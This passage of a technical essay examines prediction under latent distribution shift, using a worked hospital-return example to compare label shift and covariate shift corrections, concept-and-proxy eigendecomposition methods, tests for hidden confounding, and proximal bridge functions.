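The fourth row follows the procedure of Lipton and colleagues, who set negative weights to zero before retraining. The estimated return rate of 1.62 implies a negative weight for patients who did not return. Setting that weight to zero excludes them from retraining, so the retrained model predicts that everybody returns. The estimate goes in the wrong direction because severe symptoms accompany a higher return rate at hospital P. The method therefore converts an increase in severe symptoms into a higher estimated return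 rate, but the increase comes from greater poverty, which lowers returns. Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first things to try even when label shift does not hold, but in this example it would make the predictions worse.

A smaller shift would give no such warning. If the share of patients who struggle to pay rose only to 0.3, the estimated return rate would be 0.87, which is a possible value, but the true rate would be 0.54.

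Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared the corrections in a simulation with continuous inputs and the same change in U, from 0.1 to 0.9. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the target population, the source model scored 0.686. Covariate shift weighting lowered the score to 0.327, and label shift weighting barely changed it, giving 0.685 with the true label frequencies and 0.679 with estimated ones. Reweighting by the recorded U raised it to 0.917, almost as high as a model trained on target labels (0.919). In the source population, the model reweighted by U scored 0.784, against 0.956 for the source model, because the best predictor for one population is not the best for the other.

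This measure cannot show any benefit from label shift adjustment, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor and so leaves their ranking unchanged. In theory, covariate shift weighting leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so its low score needs a separate explanation. A likely cause is that a few source cases received most of the weight.

### When a latent shift is harmless

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also derive the error that each standard correction makes even with unlimited data. In both cases it is the square of a sum over the groups:

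- Covariate shift adjustment: Σᵤ P(Y|X, U=u) · [P(U=u|X) − Q(U=u|X)]
- Label shift adjustment: P(X)/Q(X) · Σᵤ P(Y|X, U=u) · P(U=u|X) · [Q(Y)/P(Y) − w(u)]

Two of their claims are not true in general: that the first error is non-zero whenever the distributions of X and U both shift, and that the second is zero only if there is no shift.

With two groups, the first sum is a product. One factor is the difference between the groups' outcome rates at a given X, and the other is the change in the group share at that X. For patients with severe symptoms, it is (0.3 − 0.9) × (0.182 − 0.947) = 0.459, which is the gap between 0.791 and 0.332. The error is therefore zero in two cases:

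- **Y does not depend on U given X.** This is the case of covariate shift.
- **X determines U.** Each value of X then occurs in only one group, so the group share at that X is 0 or 1 in both populations.

With three or more groups, the changes can also cancel by coincidence. If the return rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the middle group gains share equally from the other two, the average rate stays the same.

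The second error is zero when X carries no information about U beyond what Y provides, because label shift then holds exactly. The published argument shows that if anything has shifted, w(u) must differ from Q(Y)/P(Y) in at least one group. But the sum can still be zero if its positive and negative terms cancel.

These exceptions do not undermine the method. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assume elsewhere that the data contain only the independences the graph implies, which rules out both exceptions. They also acknowledge that the source predictor would remain optimal if X perfectly revealed U or Y, and they designed their simulated data to avoid this.

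The second case suggests collecting enough inputs to reveal U, but under a large shift they must reveal it almost perfectly. If a source patient's symptoms and history leave a 1 per cent chance of money troubles, a target patient with the same record has a 45 per cent chance, because the shift in the rate of money troubles from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 81.

A shift can also change the probabilities without changing any decisions. For patients without severe symptoms, the chance of return falls from 0.486 to 0.2, but the yes-or-no prediction is "will not return" at both hospitals.

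### How often the relation changes in real data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of a model's loss of accuracy comes from a change in Y given X. They trained 22 kinds of model, in more than 86,000 configurations, on five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They then compared errors in the source and the target on inputs that are common in both. Unfamiliar inputs cannot explain a difference there, so they attributed it to a change in Y given X.

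| Outcome to predict | Source → target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
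| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues found that a change in Y given X accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2 per cent of the population pairs that lost more than 8 points. The exact figure is doubtful because the paper's introduction gives 80 per cent. The paper also gives 169 as both the number of pairs with such a loss and the number of all possible pairs, even though the last pair in the table lost only 6.4 points. The pattern also depends on which populations are compared. In older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, such as white men and non-white women, the relation between X and Y was largely the same across groups. Liu and colleagues did not study medical data.

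We cannot tell from the percentages whether hidden variables or changed mechanisms are responsible, but one case study points to a hidden variable. The income model did worst in Puerto Rico on college-educated people in fields such as business and education, so Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered and added English proficiency from the original census records. The loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. We would expect this if proficiency affects income similarly in both places but is distributed differently. Adding the same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so which variable to add depends on which confounder shifts between the two populations.

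A later paper, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), extends the testing to 7,650 pairs of places in three of the census datasets. It attributes changes in Y given X to missing variables and hidden confounders, and warns that the source data may contain little information about the target.

### Which checks can reveal a change

Unlabelled target inputs cannot show that the relation between X and Y has changed if those inputs also occur in the source, because covariate shift alone could explain them. The second world described earlier is an example.

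Inputs can sometimes rule out the other assumptions. In the example, the share of severe symptoms must be between 24.2 and 56.1 per cent under label shift, and between 40 and 80 per cent under latent shift. The observed 76 per cent rules out label shift but is consistent with both latent shift and covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check, which reweights the source inputs by the estimated label ratios and tests whether they then match the target inputs. Even a perfect match would not prove label shift.

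A few target labels are much more informative. If hospital Q followed up 20 patients with severe symptoms, on average about 16 would return at the source rate and about 7 at the true target rate. At the source rate, the chance that 7 or fewer return is below 1 in 10,000. Reliably detecting a smaller change, such as a fall from 0.79 to 0.74, would take roughly 500 patients.

Labels can also help repair the model. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the California training data. Accuracy improved more when the cases came from the groups for whom the income relation differed most than when they were sampled at random. But identifying those groups already required labelled target data.

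Labels from two hospitals are not enough to tell why the relation changed. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) considers a hidden variable that causes both X and Y, and compares data from before and after a change. If there were no hidden confounder, a change in the distribution of Y given its causes would mean that the mechanism behind Y had changed. But with a hidden confounder, conditional independence tests cannot determine whether the mechanism changed, because the same data fit both possibilities.

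Data from many populations can help if their mechanisms vary independently. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) develops a test that compares pairs of patients from the same hospital. Given the first patient's symptoms, the second patient's symptoms should not help predict whether the first patient returns. If they do, the likely reason is a confounder whose distribution differs between hospitals.

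Suppose there are many hospitals, half like P and half like Q, and we choose a patient with severe symptoms. That patient returns with probability 0.447 if a second patient from the same hospital also has severe symptoms, and 0.596 if the second patient does not. The probabilities differ because the second patient's symptoms are evidence about the hospital's income mix, and therefore about the first patient's income.

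Without the independence assumption, the test can falsely indicate confounding, for example if hospitals with sicker patients also tend to offer better follow-up care. The test also requires either the confounder's distribution or the mechanism behind the symptoms to vary between hospitals, and a latent shift meets that condition. In practice, the test is limited mainly by the number of hospitals, which acts as the sample size. Using many pairs of patients from each hospital makes the test more sensitive, but in simulations its success still depended heavily on the number of hospitals. It also became less sensitive when Karlsson and Krijthe adjusted for more recorded confounders.

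A second test, from *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025), fits one model of the input and one of the outcome at each hospital, then checks whether their coefficients vary together. In the earlier linear example, a hospital where U has mean μ has an average input of μ and a regression line of 1.5X + μ/2, so the average input and the intercept rise and fall together across hospitals. This test detected confounding more often than the first in simulations and in data based on twin births in different American states, but it gives more false alarms when the fitted models have the wrong form. A positive result can therefore mean hidden confounding, dependent mechanisms or a poor model.

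Karlsson and Krijthe also tested whether the outcome depends on the hospital once the inputs are known. This test worked best when there were few hospitals, but it also gave positive results when the outcome's mechanism varied without hidden confounding. Those positives are still correct for someone who only wants to know whether a predictor will carry over, because P(Y|X) did differ. But they can mislead someone choosing a correction, because reweighting by U assumes that the mechanisms are unchanged.

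With more recorded variables, the pattern of changes may reveal what kind of hidden variable is responsible. In *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026) show that a shift in a hidden confounder typically changes the observed mechanisms of all the variables it directly affects, and changes them in the same populations. A shift in how people are selected into the data also changes variables further upstream. Their algorithm uses this difference to tell confounding from selection. In the hospital example, it would wrongly label the shift as selection, because X and Y both change and the data contain no variable upstream of X that stays the same.

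Researchers have also looked for tests that need only one population. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) proposes one, on the grounds that multi-population methods usually require visible shifts or additional experimental data. Karlsson and Krijthe hold that a single dataset cannot, in general, show whether hidden confounding is present, so such a test needs further assumptions about how the variables are related. Even a correct positive result from hospital P alone would not show whether the confounder is distributed differently at hospital Q.

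## What can be recovered from a concept and a proxy seen only in the source?

The reweighting formula requires source records that include the hidden confounder U, which often was not recorded. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proved that a concept C and a proxy W can be used instead. If hospital P's records contain X, C, W and Y, and hospital Q's contain only X, then Q(Y|X) is identified under the assumptions below. They proved this by working out how each hidden group behaves at hospital P and then applying the reweighting formula. Kusner and colleagues had already proved the result when every variable is categorical. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues extended it to continuous observed variables, but U must still be categorical.

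### Concepts as a bottleneck

The variable C comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues formalised in 2020. Such a model first predicts the concepts from the raw inputs, then predicts the outcome from the concepts alone. In the hospital example, it would predict the physician's summary from the raw record, and then the disease from that summary. People can read the summary, which helps them find out why a prediction went wrong. According to Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, earlier work showed that these models are robust to covariate shift.

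A latent shift generally changes both P(C|X) and P(Y|C), however, so a concept bottleneck model from hospital P would need adapting like any other.

The new method instead uses concepts to detect the groups, which is possible because X and Y are independent among patients who share both C and U. The method uses C and W only during training, so hospital Q doesn't have to record either.

### What the theorem assumes

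Let k_U be the number of groups that U defines, and k_X and k_W the number of categories of X and W. For categorical data, the assumptions are:

- U influences X, C, Y and W, and the only other arrows are X → C and C → Y. It follows that W is independent of X, C and Y given U, and that Y is independent of X and W given C and U. The data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.
- The shift is a latent shift, and every group in the target also occurs in the source.
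- There are no more groups than categories of X or of W: k_U ≤ k_X and k_U ≤ k_W.
- The groups differ enough in X and W for the equations below to have a unique solution. In matrix terms, every linear system has rank at least k_U.
- For a given concept value c and outcome y, the probability P(y|c,u) is different in every group.

With two groups, the rank condition mainly requires that X and W each have different distributions in the two groups. With three or more groups, pairwise differences are not enough. For example, if the middle-income group's distribution over regions were halfway between the poor and rich groups' distributions, a region's share of middle-income patients would be indistinguishable from an even mixture of poor and rich patients.

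The analyst also has to decide how many groups there are. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest assuming as many groups as the proxy has categories, or merging proxy categories if there is reason to think there are fewer groups. A region variable with three categories cannot separate four income groups. Combining several proxies gives more categories, but each added proxy makes the independence assumption harder to satisfy, as *Negative controls* points out about a related method.

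### How the eigendecomposition finds the groups

Among patients with the same concept value, the variables X, W and Y are three indications of U, and they are independent of one another once U is fixed. Any association between them must therefore come from U. The method uses the pattern of these associations to work out what the groups are like.

The technique goes back to Kuroki and Pearl (2014), who derived conditions for recovering causal effects from proxies of an unmeasured confounder in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*. In this graph, their result gives the effect of the concept on the outcome, P(Y|do(C)). Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed that the same construction recovers every distribution that involves U, as adapting to a new population requires.

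Suppose that physicians at hospital P give some patients a particular summary c, and that W=1 means that a patient lives in a poor district. The records show the following shares of the patients with that summary:

| Patients with summary c | Share | Share who also returned |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.6 |
| Poor district (W=1) | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Severe symptoms (X=1) | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Poor district and severe symptoms | 0.36 | 0.132 |

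The method puts the first column of numbers in a matrix A and the second in a matrix B. In each matrix, the top row covers all patients and the bottom row covers those with severe symptoms. The right-hand column covers only patients in poor districts. So A has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.36), and B has rows (0.6, 0.21) and (0.30, 0.132).

What the records do not show is how these numbers came about. Half of the patients with this summary struggle to pay for basic needs. Of those, 80 per cent have severe symptoms, 80 per cent live in a poor district and 30 per cent return. For the other half, the figures are 40, 20 and 90 per cent. (These numbers are compatible with the earlier hospital example as long as the physicians' summary has at least three grades.)

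Each group contributes one layer to A, and the two layers add up to the whole matrix. B consists of the same layers, except that each is multiplied by the group's return rate. In matrix notation,

A = RᵀMS and B = RᵀMΛS

Here S has one row for each group, (1, P(W=1|u)), and R has the rows (1, P(X=1|c,u)). M and Λ are diagonal matrices, with the group shares P(u|c) in M and the return rates P(y|c,u) in Λ. The analyst knows A and B but none of the four factors. Multiplying B by the inverse of A cancels R and M:

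A⁻¹B = S⁻¹ΛS, or equivalently S(A⁻¹B) = ΛS

The second form means that multiplying a row of S by A⁻¹B gives the same row, scaled by that group's return rate. Such a row is called a left eigenvector of A⁻¹B, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Standard software computes both from A⁻¹B alone.

In the example, A⁻¹B has rows (1.1, 0.16) and (−1, 0.1). Its eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, 1.2, and multiply to its determinant, 0.27, so they are 0.9 and 0.3, the two return rates. An eigenvector is determined only up to a multiple, but every row of S starts with 1, which fixes the scale. Multiplying (1, w) by A⁻¹B gives a first entry of 1.1 − w, which must equal the eigenvalue. So w is 0.2 for the group with return rate 0.9 and 0.8 for the group with rate 0.3, which are the correct values of P(W=1|U).

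The example also shows why the outcome probabilities must differ. If both groups returned at the same rate, B would be A multiplied by that rate and every row vector would be an eigenvector, so the data for summary c would not identify the true proxy rates.

Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes*, trace this line of work to Kruskal's uniqueness theorem, which gives conditions under which only one set of simple layers adds up to a given three-way array of numbers. The theorem applies here because the probabilities of X, W and Y among patients with the same concept form such an array. Guo and colleagues use three proxies for a hidden outcome. Two must vary richly with the hidden variable, but the third only needs a different distribution for each value of that variable. The assumptions about latent shift follow the same pattern, with X and W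 meeting the stronger requirement and Y the weaker one.

### From the proxy to the target prediction

Once P(W|U) is known, the proxy is like a diagnostic test with known error rates, and the remaining steps correct for those errors. We work through these steps for patients with severe symptoms, returning to the full population of hospital P, where 10 per cent struggle to pay.

1. Find the group shares at each value of X. Among patients with severe symptoms, 30.9 per cent live in a poor district. If everyone struggled to pay, the figure would be 80 per cent, and if no one did, it would be 20 per cent. The share who struggle is therefore (0.309 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.182. The same calculation for patients without severe symptoms gives 0.036.
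2. Find the weights w(u) by comparing how common severe symptoms are at the two hospitals. With the shares from step 1, the moment equations give 9 and 0.111, as they did when hospital P recorded U.
3. Find each group's return rate at each value of X. Among patients with severe symptoms, 61.8 per cent of those in poor districts return and 86.8 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, 47.1 per cent of the former struggle to pay and 5.3 per cent of the latter. If a and b are the return rates of the two groups, then 0.618 = 0.471a + 0.529b and 0.868 = 0.053a + 0.947b, so a = 0.3 and b = 0.9.
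4. Put these numbers into the reweighting formula. The prediction for a target patient with severe symptoms is 0.332, the true rate.

If living in a poor district itself made patients less likely to return, the two equations in step 3 would attribute that effect to income.

### Why it doesn't matter which group is which

The eigendecomposition finds two groups but does not show which of them struggles to pay. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues number the groups in order of their eigenvalues. The numbering does not affect the result because the reweighting formula sums over all groups. Swapping the numbers only reorders the terms, since each return rate keeps its own share and weight.

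But the groups must keep the same numbers throughout. If an analyst repeated the decomposition for every concept value and sorted the groups by return rate each time, a group's number could change. This would happen if patients who struggle to pay returned less often than other patients after one diagnosis and more often after another. The algorithm avoids this by decomposing the data for one concept value and one outcome, then using the resulting proxy rates in every later step.

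The labels do matter for some other questions. Guo and colleagues want to find the average effect of a treatment on a hidden outcome, which requires knowing which hidden category stands for which outcome. They therefore add an assumption, for example that some known feature of a proxy's distribution rises with the outcome. Hospital Q can predict returns without this kind of information, but would need it to estimate how many of its patients struggle to pay.

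### Why both C and W are needed

Counting the observed quantities and the unknowns gives a first impression of what the data can determine. If X, C, W and Y are all binary, their joint distribution in the source has 16 probabilities that sum to one, so 15 are free. The graph has 13 unknowns: one for P(U), two each for P(W|U) and P(X|U), and four each for P(C|X,U) and P(Y|C,U). Hospital Q adds one observed quantity, its share of severe symptoms, and one unknown, its share of patients who struggle to pay.

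The same count for other graphs is less favourable:

| Graph, with binary variables | Observed quantities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed graph | 15 | 13 |
| Without C, so that X → Y | 7 | 9 |
| Without W | 7 | 11 |
| With an added arrow X → Y | 15 | 17 |
| With an added arrow W → Y | 15 | 17 |
| With an added arrow X → W | 15 | 15 |

We generally cannot recover the full distribution when there are more unknowns than observed quantities, but having enough observed quantities does not guarantee recovery. The assumed graph has 15 observed quantities and 13 unknowns, yet we cannot recover the groups if the proxy is pure noise or if the groups have identical outcome rates.

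Without C, X and Y remain associated within each income group, so their association need not come from U. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that work on estimating causal effects in this situation assumes we also know the true U for some of the patients, the proxy's error rates, or a prior distribution for those rates. Without W, causal effects are not identified in general either.

The concept C must also leave out some information about X. If C were a copy of X, all patients with the same C would have the same X, so one row of A would be a multiple of the other and A would have no inverse. A useful concept therefore captures everything about X that directly affects the outcome, but still lets X vary among patients with the same C.

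The direction of cause and effect matters less. Kusner and colleagues show that the result also holds if the outcome causes the concept and the concept causes the inputs, for example when a disease produces a syndrome that shows up in test results. In that graph, too, X and Y are independent given C and U.

### Which added arrows break the proof

Any arrow between W and X, C or Y breaks the proof, because W is then no longer independent of the other variables given U. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suspect that the condition is necessary, but they do not prove it. They point out that some results about the effect of C on Y allow the arrow W → Y, including those in Lee and Bareinboim's *Causal identification with matrix equations* (2021). Those results identify the causal effect without recovering P(W|U) or the full distribution.

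An arrow from X to Y is probably the more common problem. It means that the inputs affect the outcome in a way the concepts miss, and a physician's summary is unlikely to contain everything relevant in a patient's record. B then no longer consists of the same layers as A, because within a group, the return rate differs between patients with and without severe symptoms.

A small direct effect is enough to distort the results. Suppose that, among patients with summary c, return rates in both income groups are 10 percentage points lower for those without severe symptoms. The rates for those with severe symptoms are still 0.3 and 0.9. The top row of B then changes from (0.6, 0.21) to (0.56, 0.196), and the rest of the two matrices stays the same. The eigenvalues become 0.775 and 0.325, and the proxy rates come out as 0.142 and 0.891 instead of 0.2 and 0.8.

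All four numbers look like reasonable probabilities, so the error is not obvious from them. If we use these proxy rates in the remaining steps, the estimated share of hospital Q's patients who struggle to pay is 1.63, which is impossible. With a smaller shift, the mistake would be harder to notice. If the true share were 0.3, the estimate would be 0.53.

The assumptions can be partly checked, because the proxy rates depend only on U and so should be the same whichever value of C they are calculated from. In the binary case, each value of C gives two proxy rates, and requiring the two pairs to match accounts for the two surplus quantities in the count. A direct effect of X on Y would usually make the pairs differ. Agreement could not confirm the assumptions about C and W, but a clear disagreement in a large dataset would show that at least one assumption is false.

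### Continuous and high-dimensional data

For continuous X and W, operators on functions replace the matrices, but the argument is otherwise much the same. The theorem requires the groups' distributions of W to be linearly independent, and also their distributions of X for some value of the concept. This requirement replaces the limit that the number of categories placed on the number of groups. The condition is stated only for pairs of groups. That is enough for two groups, but with three or more, the proof requires that no group's distribution be a weighted combination of the others.

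The theorem also requires k_U values of X at which the group shares form an invertible matrix. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since one typical patient from each group would satisfy it.

Estimation is a bigger obstacle than identification. The method needs the probability densities of X and W, which are very hard to estimate when X is an image or a full health record. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead propose using an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each record into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the record from it. Here the code is a group label that represents U.

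The decoder follows the causal graph. It uses separate networks to reconstruct X and W from the group label alone, C from the label and X, and Y from the label and C. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty when the overall distribution of group labels is far from uniform. This type of model is called a Wasserstein autoencoder. After training, the encoder assigns a label to every source patient. One ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from X, and another learns to predict the outcome from X and the label. From there, the procedure is the same as if hospital P had recorded U.

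The identification theorem provides some justification. If its assumptions hold, every model that satisfies them and reproduces the source data gives the same Q(Y|X), so it doesn't matter how we find one. But the theorem does not cover models with more groups than proxy categories, and the autoencoder in the experiments had ten possible group labels, while the simulated data had two groups and a proxy with two categories. Even so, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that allowing more labels worked better.

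### What the simulations show

All the experiments use simulated data to show that the approach can work. Kusner and colleagues tested the eigendecomposition on categorical data with three hidden groups and between 500 and 1,000,000 cases from each population. Even in small samples, the unadapted source predictor had nearly three times the error of their method, or more. As the samples grew, the method's error approached the error of estimating Q(Y|X) directly from labelled target data.

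The later experiments have two groups. The share of cases with U=1 is 0.1 in the source and up to 0.9 in the target, and each dataset has 10,000 cases. X consists of two continuous measurements, C of three yes-or-no concepts, and W and Y are binary. To test the categorical method, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues first sorted the values of X into two clusters. Under the largest shift, adaptation reduced the root mean squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.194 to 0.056. This removed most of the error, but the remainder was still much larger than the 0.004 error of an estimate from labelled target data.

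For continuous X, the measure is the same ranking score as before, the AUROC. The table shows the scores of the two autoencoders, trained with the noisiest proxy, next to the scores already given for the largest shift.

| Method | AUROC in the target |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the source | 0.686 |
| Autoencoder, unstructured decoder | 0.673 |
| Autoencoder, decoder that follows the graph | 0.813 |
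| Reweighting with U known in the source | 0.917 |
| Training on labelled target data | 0.919 |

The structured autoencoder closed a little over half of the gap between ordinary training and training on target labels, but its results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.037 compared with 0.001 for ordinary training. The unstructured version had the same data but did no better than ordinary training, so the improvement came from building the graph into the model. That graph is correct by construction in a simulation, but on real data the decoder would impose it even if it were wrong.

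In the supplementary results, the structured autoencoder raised accuracy in the target from 0.797 to 0.892, but covariate shift weighting reached 0.920 even though it ranked cases worse than chance. This is probably because about nine in ten target cases have the same outcome, so a model can score about 0.92 by predicting that outcome for everyone. The autoencoder's advantage is clearer in its predicted probabilities. Their cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.253, against 0.398 for ordinary training and 0.421 for covariate shift weighting.

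Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also varied the noise in the proxy in their simulation. The proxy indicated the correct group in about 84 per cent of cases at the highest noise level, 98 per cent at the middle level and 99.9 per cent at the lowest. With the two more accurate proxies, both the autoencoder and the continuous version of the eigendecomposition reduced the damage from the shift. With the noisiest proxy, the autoencoder still helped, but the eigendecomposition did worse than ordinary training.

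A proxy that is right 84 per cent of the time is fairly good, and a patient's region probably predicts income less accurately. The eigendecomposition also benefited from density estimates centred on the simulation's true group means, which a real analyst would not know.

The 2-by-2 example shows one reason for the sensitivity to noise. Inverting A means dividing by its determinant, 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, which is the covariance of X and W among patients with summary c. If the proxy rates were 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the determinant would be 0.01, and the same sampling error in A or B would change A⁻¹B roughly six times as much.

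Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Suitable concepts and proxies may be unavailable or may not satisfy the assumptions. Models with hidden variables are hard to tune, and the results depended on several choices in preprocessing and training. The paper gives no error bounds for the final predictor, and its theorems do not cover a continuous U, such as income measured on a scale instead of in groups. It is unknown whether recording C at hospital Q as well would make the predictions more precise.

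Later work addresses some of the practical problems. *Prediction Under Latent Subgroup Shifts with High-Dimensional Observations* (Walker and colleagues, 2023) recovers categorical groups with a different type of model, and reports that it adapts correctly when both the inputs and the proxy are images, where earlier methods fail to scale. Other methods avoid recovering the groups. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) contrasts Kuroki and Pearl's decomposition with an approach based on bridge functions, which average over U without estimating its distribution. Tsai and colleagues applied the bridge-function approach to domain adaptation, and in their experiments it outperformed methods that explicitly recover the hidden confounder.

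## Can a predictor adapt without recovering the hidden variable?

The target prediction needs only an average over the hidden groups, not the description of each group that the eigendecomposition provides. A bridge function gives that average directly. It is a function of the proxy and other observed variables whose mean given U equals the mean outcome given U.

In the hospital example, patients with severe symptoms return with probability 0.3 if they struggle to pay and 0.9 if they do not. Suppose, as before, that 80 per cent of those who struggle to pay live in a poor district (W=1), against 20 per cent of the others. Now give each patient with severe symptoms a score of 0.1 in a poor district and 1.1 elsewhere. The average scores are:

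- Patients who struggle to pay: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.3
- Other patients: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.9

The average score equals the return rate in each group, so these scores form a bridge function. This equality therefore also holds in any mixture of the two groups. A hospital that knows the scores can average them over its own patients to get the right return rate, whatever its income mix.

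Only the average of the scores is meaningful. The scores are not predictions for individual patients, and 1.1 is too large to be a probability. At hospital Q, patients with severe symptoms return with probability 0.308 in poor districts and 0.409 elsewhere.

### From causal effects to adaptation

Bridge functions come from proximal causal inference, which uses proxies to estimate the effect of a treatment when a confounder is unrecorded. *Proximal Causal Learning with Kernels* (Mastouri, Zhu et al., 2021) gives the example of estimating how repeating a school year affects children's maths scores. The confounder is a child's willingness to learn, and the proxies are results from a cognitive and behavioural test taken before and after the repeated year.

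The method needs two proxies, W and Z. Given U, W must be unrelated to both the treatment A and Z. Given U and A, Z must be unrelated to the outcome. The bridge h is then a solution of

E[Y|a,z] = Σ_w h(a,w) · P(w|a,z)

for all values of a and z. The data contain everything in this equation except h. Averaging h(a,w) over the whole population's distribution of W gives the average outcome if everyone received treatment a.

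Kuroki and Pearl had obtained causal effects by first finding the proxy's error rates, P(W|U). *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) showed that the data can determine the effect even when they do not determine those rates.

The drawback is that an analyst must know which role each proxy can play. In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020), Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues consider this easier to judge than whether the data record every confounder, although the data cannot confirm either assumption.

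Tsai and colleagues adapted the method to prediction by giving the roles to other variables:

| Role | Causal effects | Adaptation with concepts | Adaptation with several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly on Y | Treatment A | Concept C | Inputs X |
| Varies with U but has no further effect on Y | Proxy Z | Inputs X | Which source a patient comes from |
| Enters the bridge as the proxy | W | W | W |

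### Why one bridge serves both populations

In the version with concepts, the bridge h(w,c) must satisfy the following equation for every x and c in the source, where E_P is an average in the source and E_Q an average in the target:

E_P[Y|c,x] = Σ_w h(w,c) · P(w|c,x)

Tsai and colleagues prove that the target prediction is then

E_Q[Y|x] = Σ_{w,c} h(w,c) · Q(w,c|x)

This is the source's bridge, averaged over the proxies and concepts of target patients with inputs x. The proof has four steps.

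1. Both sides of the source equation are averages over the hidden groups, with the same weights P(u|c,x). The left side averages E[Y|c,u], because X adds nothing about Y given C and U. The right side averages Σ_w h(w,c) · P(w|u), because W depends only on U.
2. Write g(u) for the difference between these two quantities at a given c. The source equation requires g(u) to average to zero at every x. If the mix of groups varies enough with x, this is possible only if g(u) is zero in every group.
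3. Under latent shift, E[Y|c,u] and P(w|u) are the same in the target as in the source. So g(u) is zero in the target too, and the same h is a bridge there.
4. The target prediction is the average of E[Y|c,u] over the target's groups and concepts. Replacing E[Y|c,u] with Σ_w h(w,c) · P(w|u) gives the formula above.

Step 2 relies on completeness, the condition that the observed variables vary enough with U to reflect every difference between its values. Formally, if a function of U averages to zero at every combination of X and C, it must be zero everywhere. With two groups, it is enough that the group shares differ between two values of X among patients with the same concept. With three groups, the group shares at three values of X must be linearly independent.

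Step 3 relies on the earlier support condition, because the source equation does not constrain h for a group that hospital P never treated.

A bridge must also exist. If the same share of each income group lived in poor districts, any scores would have the same average in both groups, so they could not average 0.3 in one and 0.9 in the other. For categorical variables, a bridge exists if the groups' proxy distributions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many proxy categories as groups.

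For continuous variables, Tsai and colleagues use sufficient conditions from Miao and colleagues for a bridge to exist. One is that only the zero function of X averages to zero at every value of W and C. This condition fails in Tsai and colleagues' main simulation, where X is continuous and U has two values, because many other functions of X average to zero at both values of U. A bridge still exists because the proxy's distribution differs between those two values.

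### The bridge in numbers

The physician's summary c from the eigendecomposition example shows how the equations work with a single source. Among hospital P's patients with that summary, 60 per cent of those with severe symptoms live in poor districts and 50 per cent return. Among those without severe symptoms, the figures are 35 and 75 per cent. If a is the bridge's value in poor districts and b its value elsewhere, then

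- Severe symptoms: 0.6a + 0.4b = 0.5
- No severe symptoms: 0.35a + 0.65b = 0.75

The solution is a = 0.1 and b = 1.1. At hospital Q, 79.6 per cent of patients with severe symptoms and this summary live in poor districts, so the bridge correctly predicts a return rate of 0.796 × 0.1 + 0.204 × 1.1 = 0.304. The analyst repeats this for each summary and weights the results by how common each summary is among hospital Q's patients with severe symptoms.

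The calculation does not use the return rate of patients in poor districts. Hospital P could record neighbourhoods for some patients and returns for others, if it records symptoms and summaries for all of them. The eigendecomposition, by contrast, needs W and Y for the same patients.

The bridge also works when the proxy directly affects the outcome, but the eigendecomposition does not. Suppose that living in a poor district lowers the chance of return by 10 percentage points in both income groups. Among patients who struggle to pay, the rates could then be 0.28 in poor districts and 0.38 elsewhere. Among the others, they could be 0.82 and 0.92. The group averages are still 0.3 and 0.9, so the equations and the prediction stay the same. This works only if the direct effect is the same at both hospitals.

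If the proxy has more categories than there are groups, many bridges satisfy the source equation. Miao and colleagues prove that any of them gives the right causal effect. Any of them also works for adaptation, because step 2 of the proof applies to every solution. According to *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls* (2021), the bridge is unique when U and both proxies have the same number of categories and the matrices that link them are invertible.

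### Several sources in place of concepts

Suitable concepts are often unavailable, and Tsai and colleagues show that labelled data from several source populations can replace them. Each source r records X, W and Y and has its own distribution of U. The bridge m(w,x) must satisfy one equation per source:

E_r[Y|x] = Σ_w m(w,x) · P_r(w|x)

The target prediction is Σ_w m(w,x) · Q(w|x), so the target data must include both X and W. The inputs may affect the outcome in any way, because the bridge m(w,x) depends on x.

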